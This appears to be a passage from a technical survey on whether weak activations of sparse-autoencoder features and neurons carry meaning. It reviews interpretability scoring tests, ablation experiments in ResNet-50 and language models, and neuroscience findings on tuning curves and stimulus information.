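The intruder test from the previous section also avoids labels. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (ICLR 2026) describes a variation that bears more directly on whether weak and strong activations mean the same thing. All five texts activate the feature, but four come from one decile and the intruder comes from another. If the feature responded to a single concept that was either present or absent, the deciles would look alike and the judge would do no better than chance (20 percent). If it measured a graded quantity, distant deciles would be easier to tell apart than nearby ones, and accuracy would not depend on which of the two deciles supplied the intruder.

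Neither pattern fits the results for 3,700 features. When four texts came from the highest decile and the intruder came from the lowest, a language model found the intruder 51 percent of the time. When most of the texts came from low deciles, it almost never beat chance, and it found a strongly activating intruder only about 13 percent of the time. The paper concludes that most features are not both all-or-nothing and devoted to a single concept.

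The lopsided result suggests that units with two clean, separate concepts are probably not typical, since one strong A among four weak Bs would be easy to find in the invented unit. More likely, strong examples share a tight theme, from which a weak example often stands out, while weak examples vary so much that nothing stands out among them. People and models can still tell weak examples from inactive text, so the weak examples must have something in common, at least for many features. This fits a label that is too narrow better than one that is entirely wrong, although a model's failure to find a pattern doesn't prove that there isn't one.

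### Random baselines and unstable scores

A high score doesn't establish that a feature is meaningful, because features with nearly random directions can also score well. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points. They wrote each feature's label from up to 15 of its top examples, then tested the label on 50 texts that activated the feature at varying strengths and 50 that didn't. The constrained autoencoders averaged 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

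The "nearly random" directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which still left up to 36 percent of a direction's squared length free to change. The encoder, which determines when each feature activates, could also learn freely. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder's weights at random values instead, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7. An entirely random autoencoder tested by Paulo and colleagues had median scores of 0.54 and 0.55, little better than the 0.51 for random labels.

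So these scores distinguish a trained autoencoder from a random one, but they are much worse at showing that training has found the right directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a similar problem in BERT, where the top examples for random directions shared a theme as often as those for real neurons. In both cases, a direction can activate on texts that are easy to describe even if the model doesn't use that direction. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak link (a rank correlation of 0.30) between the interpretability scores of 90 autoencoders and how well their features could steer a model's output.

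The scores also vary with choices unrelated to the feature. Van der Ben and colleagues changed the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the labelling model and the wording of the explanation, and compared the effects with those of changing the autoencoder's design. In both language models they studied, and for all four scores, these choices together accounted for more of the variance than the design did.

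In the smaller model, Pythia-160M, the draw alone accounted for 59 percent of the variance in simulation scores, and the design accounted for less than 7 percent. The draw accounted for 67 percent of the variance in purity in one model and 62 percent in the other. The design's largest share was 11 percent, for detection in the larger model, where the corpus accounted for 50 percent.

A feature's score may change between corpora because the feature is easier to describe on one kind of text than on another. That explanation doesn't apply to two draws from the same corpus, yet for simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with those on another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Each corpus had only 320,000 tokens, compared with Paulo and colleagues' 10 million, so small samples may explain part of this. Another possible cause is that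 many features mean different things at different activation levels, in which case a label would depend on which levels the draw included.

Average scores varied much less, with the mean detection score in Pythia-160M staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. Paulo and colleagues' comparison of labels averages over more than 500 features, so it is more trustworthy than the score of any one feature in it. This averaging doesn't help someone who wants to rely on a particular feature.

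The detection test in this study still used top examples, contrasting the texts that activated a feature most strongly with random inactive ones. Even perfectly stable scores would therefore be an unreliable guide to weak activations.

### Ranking and reading across the range

Two systems from late 2026 include weakly activating examples in every evaluation. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for inspecting the labels of 16,384 features in Gemma-2-9b. For each feature, it shows five examples from each of four activation quantiles, along with labels from three language models and three scores for each label. A person counts the feature as well explained only if the label matches all 20 examples and separates them from inactive text.

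The rule is strict enough to catch most labels that fit only the top of the range. If a label is wrong for half of the examples in the weakest quantile, five examples from it will include at least one mismatch 97 percent of the time. But people review only a small fraction of the features. A classifier trained on their decisions assigns the rest, using averages and other summary statistics instead of the examples. Only one of the three labelling models saw examples drawn evenly from the four quantiles, because the other two models' labels came ready-made from Neuronpedia.

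The other system, called DAME, comes from *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* and replaces the yes-or-no question with a ranking. The judge sees the label and three texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's activation range, and ranks them by activation. The score is the share of questions in which the judge gets the whole order right. Random guessing would score one in six on average.

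Yes-or-no tests such as detection and fuzzing can't reliably catch an explanation that is wrong about which activations are strong. In one experiment, each of 80 synthetic features had a correct explanation and a false one that swapped strong and medium activations but was still right about when the feature was active. The ranking test scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features. Predicting activations on a scale of fixed steps did so for 67, and the yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22.

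DAME also separates features by dominance, which is a feature's share of the total activation on an input:

$$\rho_i(x)=\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

Across more than 600 autoencoders, the most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8 percent and the rest 64.1 percent. The gap is small and was not significant for two of the seven designs, but it counts against the suggestion that poor ratings come mainly from unimportant features.

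The overall average of about 63 percent is more informative. It is what we would expect if the labels always identified the strongest text but ordered the other two correctly only 63 percent of the time, where guessing their order would give 50 percent. This would not be surprising, since the labels came from high-activation examples. Still, a poor ranking doesn't prove that a label is wrong about weak activations. If a feature only indicates whether a concept is present, a correct label gives no reason to rank one instance above another.

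To test a claim about one feature's weak activations, it is most useful to measure the label's accuracy in the lowest decile alone, which takes more than the usual ten examples. A label that fits only 74 percent of the lowest decile will still match all ten examples about one time in twenty. By the same one-in-twenty standard, 29 matches out of 29 would be good evidence that the label fits at least 90 percent of the decile. At Paulo and colleagues' prices for detection, 29 more examples cost less than a cent per feature.

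## Experiments that remove activations or edit inputs

A label can fit a unit's activations at every level even if the rest of the network doesn't use the weak ones. For example, a unit might activate weakly on dogs without any later layer using that activation. To test whether an activation affects the output, researchers remove it, usually by setting it to zero, and record how the output changes. They can also edit the input to test what makes the unit activate.

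### Setting one channel to zero

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) removed activations from the image classifier ResNet-50 as it processed the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Each neuron in this type of network produces a grid of activations covering the whole image, called a channel. Oikarinen and Weng set one channel to zero, ran the images through the network again, and repeated this for every channel.

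For each image *x* with correct class *y*, they defined the impact of channel *k* as

$$I_k(x,y)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta\mathrm{Acc}_k(x,y)-\Delta L_k(x,y)\big)$$

The accuracy term is 1 if the network classifies the image correctly only with the channel, −1 if it does so only without the channel, and 0 otherwise, divided by the number of images the intact network gets right. The loss term is the loss with the channel minus the loss without it, divided by the intact network's total loss. A positive impact means that the channel helps. They then ranked the *N* images by the channel's average activation and calculated the share of the total effect that falls on the top fraction β:

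$$TI_k(\beta)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta N}\lvert I_k(x_{(i)},y_{(i)})\rvert}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert I_k(x_{(i)},y_{(i)})\rvert}$$

Here *x*₍ᵢ₎ is the image with the *i*-th highest activation. If every image contributed equally, the top tenth would account for a tenth of the effect. The last column of the table shows values calculated for an invented unit, which the next part explains.

| Images, ranked by activation | Share of images | Share of effect, all layers | Share of effect, last block | Exponential unit |
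|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.32% | 0.27% |
| Top 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Top 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 14% | 10% |
| Top 5,000 | 10% | 31% | 39% | 33% |
| Top 25,000 | 50% | 77% | 85% | 85% |

On average, one of the top 100 images has 7.6 times the effect of a typical image and about 17 times the effect of one from the lower half of the ranking, which is a good reason to look at the top images first. But the top 100, which CLIP-Dissect uses for its labels, together account for only 1.5 percent of the total effect. MILAN, another automatic labelling method, uses the top 15, which account for a quarter of one percent.

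An activation's rank doesn't directly measure its strength, but Oikarinen and Weng report activation ranges for individual neurons. For four neurons in the last block, the lowest-ranked image in the top tenth produces only 14 to 19 percent of the neuron's maximum activation. If these neurons are typical, about 60 percent of a last-block channel's effect comes from activations below a fifth of the maximum.

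### When effect is proportional to activation

The main argument for ignoring weak activations is that strong ones have larger effects. Suppose a unit adds its activation *a* times a direction **d** to the internal state, and the output score for token *v* is the projection of that state onto a vector **u**ᵥ. Removing the activation then changes the score by

$$a\,(\mathbf{u}_v\cdot\mathbf{d})$$

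so doubling the activation doubles the effect. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, this is nearly exact. It is also exact for the last block of ResNet-50, because the network averages each channel over the image and then computes the class scores as weighted sums of these averages.

But as the exponential unit showed earlier, strong activations can have larger individual effects and still account for little of the total. If effect is proportional to activation, the top fraction β of such a unit's inputs carries a share of

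$$\beta\left(1+\ln\tfrac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

This gives the last column of the table, which is close to the measured averages at every level. The averages cover many channels with different distributions, so the match doesn't prove that any single channel behaves like this. But it shows that the proportionality argument is compatible with top examples accounting for very little of the effect.

In deeper networks, it is a conjecture that an activation's effect on the output is proportional to its size. Removing a small activation *a* changes the output by roughly *a* times a slope, but the slope depends on the rest of the input. A later neuron that computes ReLU(*a* − 2) outputs 0 when *a* is 1 and 3 when *a* is 5. If the later neuron's output instead levels off once *a* reaches 1, activations of 1 and 5 have the same effect. Strong activations have larger effects on average only if the slope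 doesn't fall too quickly as the activation rises.

Because scores are converted to probabilities nonlinearly, a weak activation can also change the probability more in a close case than a strong one does in an easy case. When a network is evenly split between two classes, raising one class's score by 0.5 moves its probability from 50 to 62 percent. When the network already gives that class a probability of 99 percent, raising its score by 5 adds less than one percentage point.

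The difference between top-100 and average images is smaller in earlier layers of ResNet-50. In the first layer, a top-100 image matters only 1.6 times as much as an average one, compared with 10 times in the last block. This might mean that the strength of an early activation has little to do with its effect, or that the ranking is a poor guide to strength in early layers. Oikarinen and Weng ranked images by the average over the whole channel, which can hide a strong response in one corner of the picture.

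### Helpful and harmful changes

The measure uses absolute values, so harmful changes count as much as helpful ones. If removing a channel raises the loss on one image and lowers it equally on another, the two changes add up instead of cancelling. The shares in the table therefore measure how much a channel changes the output, and some of that change could be interference.

How much this matters depends on how much of the effect is helpful and how much is harmful, which the published totals don't separate. Suppose the absolute effect on an average image is 1 unit. The top 100 images then contribute about 760 units, and the other 49,900 contribute about 49,240. Suppose also that the channel helps on all of the top 100. If exactly half of the effect on the other images is helpful, the helpful and harmful halves cancel, and the top 100 account for the entire net benefit. If 51 percent is helpful,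 the other images contribute a net benefit of about 985 units, more than the top 100 do. Because such a small imbalance would change the answer, the experiment would be worth repeating with signed totals.

Zero may also be an unnatural value for a channel. The formulas that Oikarinen and Weng fit to last-block neurons usually include a constant of around 0.4 or 0.5, roughly the activation to expect when none of the named concepts is present. Later layers may rely on this background level, and setting the channel to zero removes it from every image. Some researchers instead replace each activation with the channel's average. In the exponential unit, this would reduce the top tenth's share of the effect only slightly, from 33 percent to 31 percent, assuming that the effect is proportional to the size of the change.

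### Explaining a neuron as a weighted sum

Oikarinen and Weng propose explanations that cover the whole range. Each one is a weighted sum of concepts, which predicts the neuron's activation on an image:

$$s(x)=\sum_i w_i\,P(c_i\mid x)$$

where *P*(*c*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability that concept *c*ᵢ is present in image *x*. The invented two-concept unit from earlier would become 10 × A + 3 × B, which, unlike the merged label "A or B", links an activation near 3 to B.

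They find the weights as follows.

1. Estimate the probability that each concept is present in each image, using either the dataset's own labels or SigLIP, a more recent model similar to CLIP.
2. Fit a regression to the neuron's activations on 70 percent of the images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
3. Build a short formula one concept at a time. At each step, try the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights and keep the one that improves the predictions most.
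4. Stop at ten concepts, or when another concept would barely improve the correlation with activations on a separate set of images.

For ResNet-50, the formulas contain between four and five concepts on average. The one for neuron 136 in the last block begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. When Oikarinen and Weng divided this neuron's range into eight equal-width intervals, they found snow and skiing at high activations and dog-like animals at lower ones. Labels based on the top images cover only the first group. Oikarinen and Weng treat the two as distinct roles, but ImageNet has a class for dog sleds, so the neuron may respond to both because they appear together in pictures. The difference is milder for neuron 140, which responds to different types of birds at different levels, so "birds" would be a fair label for its whole range.

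On 10,000 images not used for fitting, the SigLIP-based predictions for last-block neurons had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations. The average was 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's labels, 0.12 for Network Dissection's and 0.09 for MILAN's. The test also used a SigLIP model to detect which concepts were present, which may have favoured the new method. With a CLIP model instead, the new method's correlation fell to 0.30, still above CLIP-Dissect's 0.17.

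A stricter test replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the loss changes on each image. A score of 1 means no change, while 0 means that the predictions do as much damage as replacing every activation with the neuron's average. The new formulas scored 0.07 and the older labels at most 0.02. These low scores are about what the correlations would lead us to expect. If damage is proportional to the size of the prediction error, a correlation of ρ gives a score of roughly

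$$1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

which is 0.07 for a correlation of 0.38. Reaching a score of 0.5 would take a correlation of 0.87. So including the weaker activations makes the explanations better, but most of what these neurons do is still unexplained. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that much of the difficulty is that the neurons have no simple explanation.

### Removing only the weak activations

Setting a whole channel to zero removes both strong and weak activations. La Rosa and colleagues came closer to isolating the weak ones in ResNet-18. Masking the weakest of the five ranges changed 9.7 percent of predictions, while masking only the top 0.5 percent of activations, the part that Network Dissection explains, changed 12.9 percent.

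The weakest range probably covers about a third of all image positions, judging by its overlap with the default labels, so removing a third of the positions did somewhat less damage than removing one in 200. Individually, strong activations matter far more than weak ones, but removing all the weak ones at once still has a substantial effect. Removing the same total amount of activation at random would help show whether this effect comes from lost information or just from disruption.

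Some of the most closely related evidence for language models concerns neurons. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that drop low-magnitude activations without retraining the model. It defines a model's critical sparsity as the largest share of activations that researchers can drop while losing at most 1 percent of performance. This share tends to be higher in larger models.

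This is good evidence that many weak activations are dispensable. But "weak" means small compared with other values in the same layer, and for labelling we care about where an activation falls in its own neuron's range. Removing small values could delete even the strongest activations of a neuron whose maximum is small, and leave nearly all the weak activations of a neuron with large values. A 1 percent drop in performance could also mean a slight decline everywhere or complete failure on one case in a hundred.

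*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes removing GPT-2's autoencoder features one at a time and comparing the output scores before and after. The measure is 100 percent if a removal changes every token's score equally, and lower if the change is concentrated on a few tokens. Features scored 10 to 14 percent, compared with 60 percent for single coordinates of the model's internal state. So features have fairly specific effects on the output, but the measure pools removals at every activation level and doesn't show whether removing weak activations has specific effects too.

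A direct test would set only the lowest three deciles of every feature to zero, feed the reconstruction back into the model and measure how much worse its predictions became. It would then compare this damage with the effect of removing a few strong activations with the same combined size. Suppose 100 features are active on a token, with nearly perpendicular directions of length 1 and activations that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. About 63 of the activations are below 1. Together they form a vector of length about 4, so removing them all moves the internal state about as far as removing a single activation of 4, and only about two of the features are that strong. If removing the weak activations did much less damage than removing a strong one of the same size, the case for ignoring weak activations would be considerably stronger.

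### Importance rankings and massive activations

A large effect doesn't always mean that a feature represents something the model uses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examined how extremely large values in a few coordinates of a language model's internal state affect these rankings. These "massive activations" are part of the model's own state and are different from strong feature activations. They usually occur at a few token positions, but they are so large that a single direction accounts for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models tested.

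Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they set each one to zero. They then trained autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

An autoencoder can rebuild the dominant direction in many equally good ways. Suppose the internal state has length 100 along that direction. One feature that points the same way can reproduce it with an activation of 100. Two features that point 60 degrees to either side can also reproduce it, each with an activation of 100, because their sideways parts cancel. Removing one of them leaves a sideways part of 87 that was not in the original state. The model's predictions then get worse, even though neither feature stands for a concept of its own and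 another training run may find a different pair.

To check this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of the top features' contributions. In the four models they tested, this reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the damage from removing the features entirely. They also trained GPT-2 autoencoders with an added penalty on the sum of activations, which discourages such pairs because two activations of 100 are penalized twice as much as one. The share of top-50 features that recurred between runs rose from 6 to 95 percent.

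The problem doesn't affect every model. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance, about nine in ten of the top features recur. In other models, the problem mainly affects the very top of the ranking, but that is where researchers usually look for important features.

The same dominant direction can make the loss of weak activations look harmless. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside that direction unexplained. A cutoff could discard much useful information and might barely change the percentage of total variance explained.

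### Inserting a few tokens

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues edited inputs to test features that seem to represent reasoning. They compared each feature's highest activation in passages of step-by-step reasoning with its highest activation in ordinary web text, and kept the 100 features that best separated the two kinds of text. They then inserted typically three of each feature's most activating tokens into 64-token web passages.

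Across their 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45 and 90 percent of the features became noticeably more active. Many of them may therefore respond to words that are common in written reasoning, such as "wait" or "but", and not to the reasoning itself. For one layer of Gemma-3-12B, Ma and colleagues also report how strong the activations were:

| Text | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
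|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 416.5 | 26.2 | 1,366.8 |
| Web text with inserted tokens | 549.8 | 68.5 | 1,971.5 |
| Reasoning text | 558.3 | 144.2 | 2,010.3 |

Inserting a few tokens closed 94 percent of the gap in activation between web text and reasoning text at both the mean and the 90th percentile, but only 36 percent at the median. Ma and colleagues conclude from the mean and the 90th percentile that a few tokens are enough to reproduce the activations seen on real reasoning. The median suggests that this holds mainly for the largest activations.

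Ma and colleagues averaged each feature over the passages before combining features, so the median probably describes the middle feature of the hundred, not the middle of one feature's range. That would fit the finding that 55 of the 100 features in this layer showed no appreciable response to insertion. A few features with very large activations dominate the mean and hide the others. The table is therefore better evidence that averages can mislead than direct evidence about weak activations. To study weak activations, Ma and colleagues would need to report the distribution for each feature separately and look at more than its highest activation in each passage.

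Ma and colleagues tested the features that didn't respond to insertion by having a language model write passages without reasoning that were meant to activate the feature, and paraphrase reasoning passages so that they no longer would. The model found counterexamples for all 248 features tested in the main experiments, and Ma and colleagues judged that none was a genuine reasoning feature. A passage without reasoning counted only if it activated the feature above half its maximum on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted only if the activation fell below 5 percent of that maximum. Activations between those thresholds counted as neither, so the test provides little evidence about what they mean.

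Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why an autoencoder might represent the words and miss the reasoning. They model the internal state on reasoning text as

$$\mathbf{h}=a\,\mathbf{v}_1+b\,\mathbf{g}$$

where **v**₁ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and **g** is content that varies from one passage to the next and is spread evenly over many other directions. Even if the autoencoder has exactly the right directions, the older sparsity penalty still shrinks every activation by λ/2, as we saw, and removes any that are smaller than that.

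Suppose the cue and the spread-out content are equally strong, with *a* = *b* = 5, and the content covers 100 directions. Each direction then has a typical strength of 0.5. With λ = 2, the cue's activation falls from 5 to 4, so it keeps 64 percent of its squared size, while the spread-out content keeps about 1 percent. Ma and colleagues use this simplified model to motivate their experiments. If it is roughly right, experiments that remove weak feature activations would underestimate how much a network relies on faint, widely spread signals, because the autoencoder would already have discarded most of them.

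## How much a neuron's weaker responses reveal about a stimulus

Removing an activation shows how much the network's output depends on it, but not how much we can learn about the input from the activation. Neuroscientists have studied this second question in brain cells for decades and have found that a neuron's strongest response can be its most informative or almost uninformative, depending on the noise and the task.

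### Naming a neuron after its peak

A tuning curve plots a neuron's average firing rate against some property of the stimulus. A cell in the visual cortex might fire most when the animal sees an edge at 45 degrees and less as the edge tilts away in either direction, which gives a bell-shaped curve. The stimulus at the curve's peak is the neuron's preferred stimulus.

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by the peak of its tuning curve, the stimulus that makes it fire most. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, give the example of columns of cells in the visual cortex, which are usually labeled by the orientation that evokes the most activity. This makes some sense because high firing rates are the easiest to distinguish from background firing. But Yarrow and Seriès (2015), in *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral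 task*, warn that the peak does not reliably indicate what information a neuron contributes.

### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how finely someone who sees only the neuron's responses could tell nearby stimuli apart. It depends on how steeply the tuning curve slopes and how much the response varies when the same stimulus is repeated. A common assumption is that spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The Fisher information at stimulus θ is then

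$$J(\theta)=\tau\,\frac{f'(\theta)^2}{f(\theta)}$$

where *f* is the firing rate, *f*′ is the slope of the tuning curve and τ is the time spent counting spikes. An unbiased estimate of the stimulus cannot have a standard error below 1/√*J*.

Suppose a neuron has no background firing, a peak of 50 spikes per second, and a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. If we count its spikes for one second, then

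$$f(\theta)=50\,e^{-\theta^2/(2\cdot 20^2)},\qquad J(\theta)=\frac{\theta^2}{20^4}\,f(\theta)$$

where θ is the angle from the peak. The information is zero at the peak and greatest at 20√2, or about 28 degrees.

| Angle from peak | Expected spikes | Share of maximum | Smallest possible error | The same with 5 background spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 50 | 100% | no limit | no limit |
| 10° | 44 | 88% | 6.0° | 6.4° |
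| 20° | 30 | 61% | 3.6° | 3.9° |
| 28° | 18 | 37% | 3.3° | 3.7° |
| 40° | 6.8 | 14% | 3.8° | 5.1° |
| 50° | 2.2 | 4% | 5.4° | 9.8° |
| 60° | 0.6 | 1% | 8.9° | 28° |

Near the peak, the curve is too flat to separate neighbouring stimuli. An edge at the peak produces 50 spikes on average and one 5 degrees away produces 48.5, but the count typically varies by 7 from one trial to the next. Moving the edge from 28 to 33 degrees away from the peak lowers the average from about 19 to 13, while the count varies by only about 4. The neuron is more useful for fine judgements at 40 degrees, where it fires at 14 percent of its maximum, than at 10 degrees, where it fires at 88 percent.

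Background firing removes much of this advantage for the weakest responses. Adding 5 background spikes per second triples the smallest possible error at 60 degrees but barely changes the error at 28 degrees. A very weak response therefore indicates the stimulus precisely only if little else produces weak responses. For a sparse autoencoder feature, the equivalent of background firing would be interference.

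The table also overstates how much the neuron reveals, for two reasons. The curve is symmetric, so 18 spikes could mean 28 degrees on either side of the peak, and it takes another neuron's response to tell which. At 60 degrees, the neuron produces no spikes in 57 percent of trials, which is too little data for an observer to get near the theoretical limit.

If the noise in different neurons is independent, their Fisher information adds up, as *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) explains. Suppose many neurons have this same curve, without background firing, and their preferred orientations are spaced one degree apart. For any edge, the neurons firing at less than half their maximum produce 24 percent of the spikes but provide 71 percent of the information, and the neuron that prefers exactly that edge provides none. But real neurons often share some of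 their noise. *Neural population coding* (Panzeri, Macke and colleagues, 2015) points out that if shared fluctuations resemble the effect of a slightly different stimulus, recording more neurons will not average them away.

### When the peak is more informative

A strong response is still informative, even though Fisher information is zero at the peak. In the example, a count of 50 spikes is good evidence that the edge lies within about 15 degrees of the peak, which rules out most orientations. Fisher information doesn't capture this because it measures only how well a stimulus can be distinguished from its immediate neighbours. *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (Azeglio, Laquitaine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two curves, one that rises and then falls and one that keeps rising. If both are equally steep at every point and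 the noise is constant, their Fisher information is identical, but only the second curve shows which side of the centre a stimulus is on.

Butts and Goldman used a broader measure, called stimulus-specific information. They start with the specific information of a response *r*, which is how much the response reduces uncertainty about the stimulus. They then average this over all the responses that a stimulus θ produces:

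$$i(r)=H[\Theta]-H[\Theta\mid r],\qquad \mathrm{SSI}(\theta)=\sum_r p(r\mid\theta)\,i(r)$$

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If eight orientations are equally likely, the uncertainty is 3 bits. A response that narrows them down to two equally likely ones leaves 1 bit, so its specific information is 2 bits.

They applied this measure to a model neuron with a bell-shaped curve and a standard deviation of 30 degrees. When the noise at the peak was 5 percent of the maximum firing rate, the neuron gave the most information about stimuli 37 degrees from the peak, where it fires at about 47 percent of its maximum. When the noise was four times as large, it gave the most information about the peak itself.

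A middling response usually comes from a narrow range of stimuli, because the curve is steep there, and this makes it informative when noise is low. With more noise, the same response could also come from a stimulus that normally produces a much higher or lower rate. A response above the normal maximum can only be a high rate that noise has raised further, so it remains a good sign that the stimulus is near the peak. The lowest responses are the least informative, since any stimulus outside the neuron's range can produce them. This model therefore supports paying attention to the middle of a unit's range, but gives less reason to examine the bottom.

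Butts and Goldman also used tuning curves and noise levels measured in real neurons. A visual cortex neuron with an average firing rate, about 39 spikes at the peak, gave the most information about its preferred orientation. The slopes of the curve became slightly more informative than the peak only when they tripled the rate, which makes Poisson noise smaller relative to the signal. In one of the cricket's four wind-sensing neurons, the most informative directions were 67 degrees from the peak, where the neuron fires at about 29 percent of its maximum. When they tripled the measured noise, the peak became the most informative direction.

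The same change occurs when other neurons are present, but it takes more noise. Butts and Goldman calculated how much information one cricket neuron adds to that from the other three. At the measured noise level, the neuron adds the most on the slopes of its tuning curve. At three times that level, it adds the most where its curve crosses its neighbours' curves. It adds the most at its peak only when the noise reaches five times the measured level.

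### Larger populations and curves that keep rising

Yarrow and Seriès extended the analysis to larger populations and to monotonic tuning curves, which rise from a low baseline to a plateau instead of falling again after a peak. Neurons that respond to brightness, loudness or pressure often have such curves, and a feature whose activation grows with the strength of a concept might too.

In large populations, the slope provides the most information for both kinds of curve, as Fisher information predicts. For monotonic curves, the two measures agree closely with about a hundred neurons and a tenth of a second of spike counting. Since the brain usually has many neurons to draw on, this is the best theoretical reason to expect moderate responses to matter in the brain.

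The stimuli that a single monotonic neuron encodes best are harder to predict, partly because they depend on how long its spikes are counted. When Yarrow and Seriès counted spikes for only 5 milliseconds, most trials produced none, whatever the stimulus, so silence revealed little and strong stimuli were encoded best. With somewhat longer counting times, a low count became good evidence that the stimulus was on the baseline. If the plateau covered more of the possible stimuli than the baseline did, low counts were more informative than high ones because they narrowed down the stimulus more. With even longer counting times, the slope became the most informative part of the tuning curve.

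They conclude that "it is not safe to assume that strong neuronal responses are informative" and suggest that moderate responses are perhaps more often the most informative. But their simulations assume independent Poisson noise and identical tuning curves. They also leave open whether real neural systems ever operate with so few neurons or so little time that the slope loses its advantage.

### Detection and discrimination

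Strong responses are usually better for detection (deciding whether something is present at all), while responses on the slope are better for discrimination (deciding which of several similar things it is). Separating these two tasks resolves much of the disagreement about peaks and slopes.

Butts and Goldman tested this by allowing only two possible stimuli. When these were 6 degrees apart, the model neuron was most useful if they fell on its slope, no matter how much noise there was. When they were 180 degrees apart, one of them always produced only background firing, and the neuron was most useful if the other was at its peak. Yarrow and Seriès found that the most useful position shifts from the slope to the peak when the stimuli are about one slope width apart. The slope width is the height of the curve divided by its steepest gradient, which is about 33 degrees for the 50-spike neuron.

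Edges are easier to detect at the same neuron's peak. Suppose it fires 5 background spikes per second, and we have only 50 milliseconds to decide whether an edge is present. If we answer yes when we count at least two spikes, we would detect 76 percent of edges at the peak and 33 percent of those at 28 degrees, and wrongly answer yes on 2.6 percent of trials without an edge. Given a full second and a higher threshold, we would detect nearly all the edges at either angle. So the stronger response helps most when there is little time or a lot of noise.

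People seem to rely on different neurons for coarse and fine judgments of motion direction. In *Integration of sensory evidence in motion discrimination*, Jazayeri and Movshon (2007) asked volunteers to judge which way dots were moving. In the coarse task the dots moved left or right, and in the fine task they moved 10 degrees to the left or right of straight up. On many trials, some dots, too few for the volunteers to notice, also moved in another direction, and Jazayeri and Movshon measured how much this biased the answers.

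In the coarse task, the bias increased as the hidden motion got closer to left or right. In the fine task, it was greatest when the hidden motion was 30 to 60 degrees from the boundary between the two answers, even though the answers were only 10 degrees from it. Each task had only three volunteers, though each completed about 5,000 trials. The evidence about which neurons mattered is also indirect, because it comes from people's choices and not from neural recordings. But Hol and Treue (2001), in *Different populations of neurons contribute to the detection and discrimination*, reached a similar conclusion by first adapting people to motion in particular directions. Detection depended on neurons tuned to the test direction, and discrimination on neurons that preferred directions 40 to 60 degrees away.

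*Auditory Cortical Neurons Convey Maximal Stimulus-Specific Information at Their Best Frequency* (Montgomery and Wehr, 2010) reports that neurons in the rat's auditory cortex are most informative about their best frequency, the sound frequency that excites them most. This pattern may not hold for more complex sounds or throughout the auditory system. *Neural Response Reliability as a Marker of the Transition of Neural Codes* finds that neurons in the auditory nerve respond most reliably at their best frequency, but that the link between reliability and best frequency gradually disappears on the way to the cortex.

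For a feature, detection could mean telling whether a text is in Arabic script, for example, and discrimination could mean telling whether an earthquake was moderate or severe. A label based on top examples may be good enough for detection even if it is misleading for discrimination.

Stimulus-specific information can itself mislead when a concept is rare. The weakest activations of Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature raise the probability of Arabic from 0.13 percent to 25 percent, which multiplies the odds by about 250. But they also increase uncertainty about whether the token is Arabic from 0.01 to 0.81 bits, because an observer who was almost certain it was not Arabic now thinks it might be. The specific information of these activations is therefore negative. Yarrow and Seriès describe the same effect for unexpected stimuli, and note that the observer's beliefs still move closer to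 the truth. The change in the odds is a better measure for detecting something rare.

### Do these results apply to artificial units?

Applying a tuning curve to an artificial unit requires some assumptions that often fail, most obviously that the unit's responses are noisy. An artificial unit normally gives the same activation for the same input, so in principle even a tiny difference in activation could distinguish two stimuli. Researchers can still calculate Fisher information if they assume the activations are noisy, as *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) does for image models. But *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) shows that the result depends on the size and shape of the assumed noise as well as on the tuning curves.

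For the bell-shaped curve with no background, the assumed noise determines which activations look most informative. If the noise is the same at every level, the response is most informative 20 degrees from the peak, at 61 percent of the maximum. With Poisson noise, it is most informative at 28 degrees, at 37 percent. If the noise shrinks in proportion to the response, the information keeps rising as the response falls towards zero. Someone could therefore support almost any view of weak activations by choosing which noise to assume.

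It would be better to measure the variation caused by aspects of the stimulus that the tuning curve leaves out, which Butts and Goldman include in their definition of variability. For example, two reports of equally strong earthquakes can activate a feature differently because one also mentions a flood. This variation can be measured even though the network is deterministic, and it would include the interference that makes weak activations hard to interpret.

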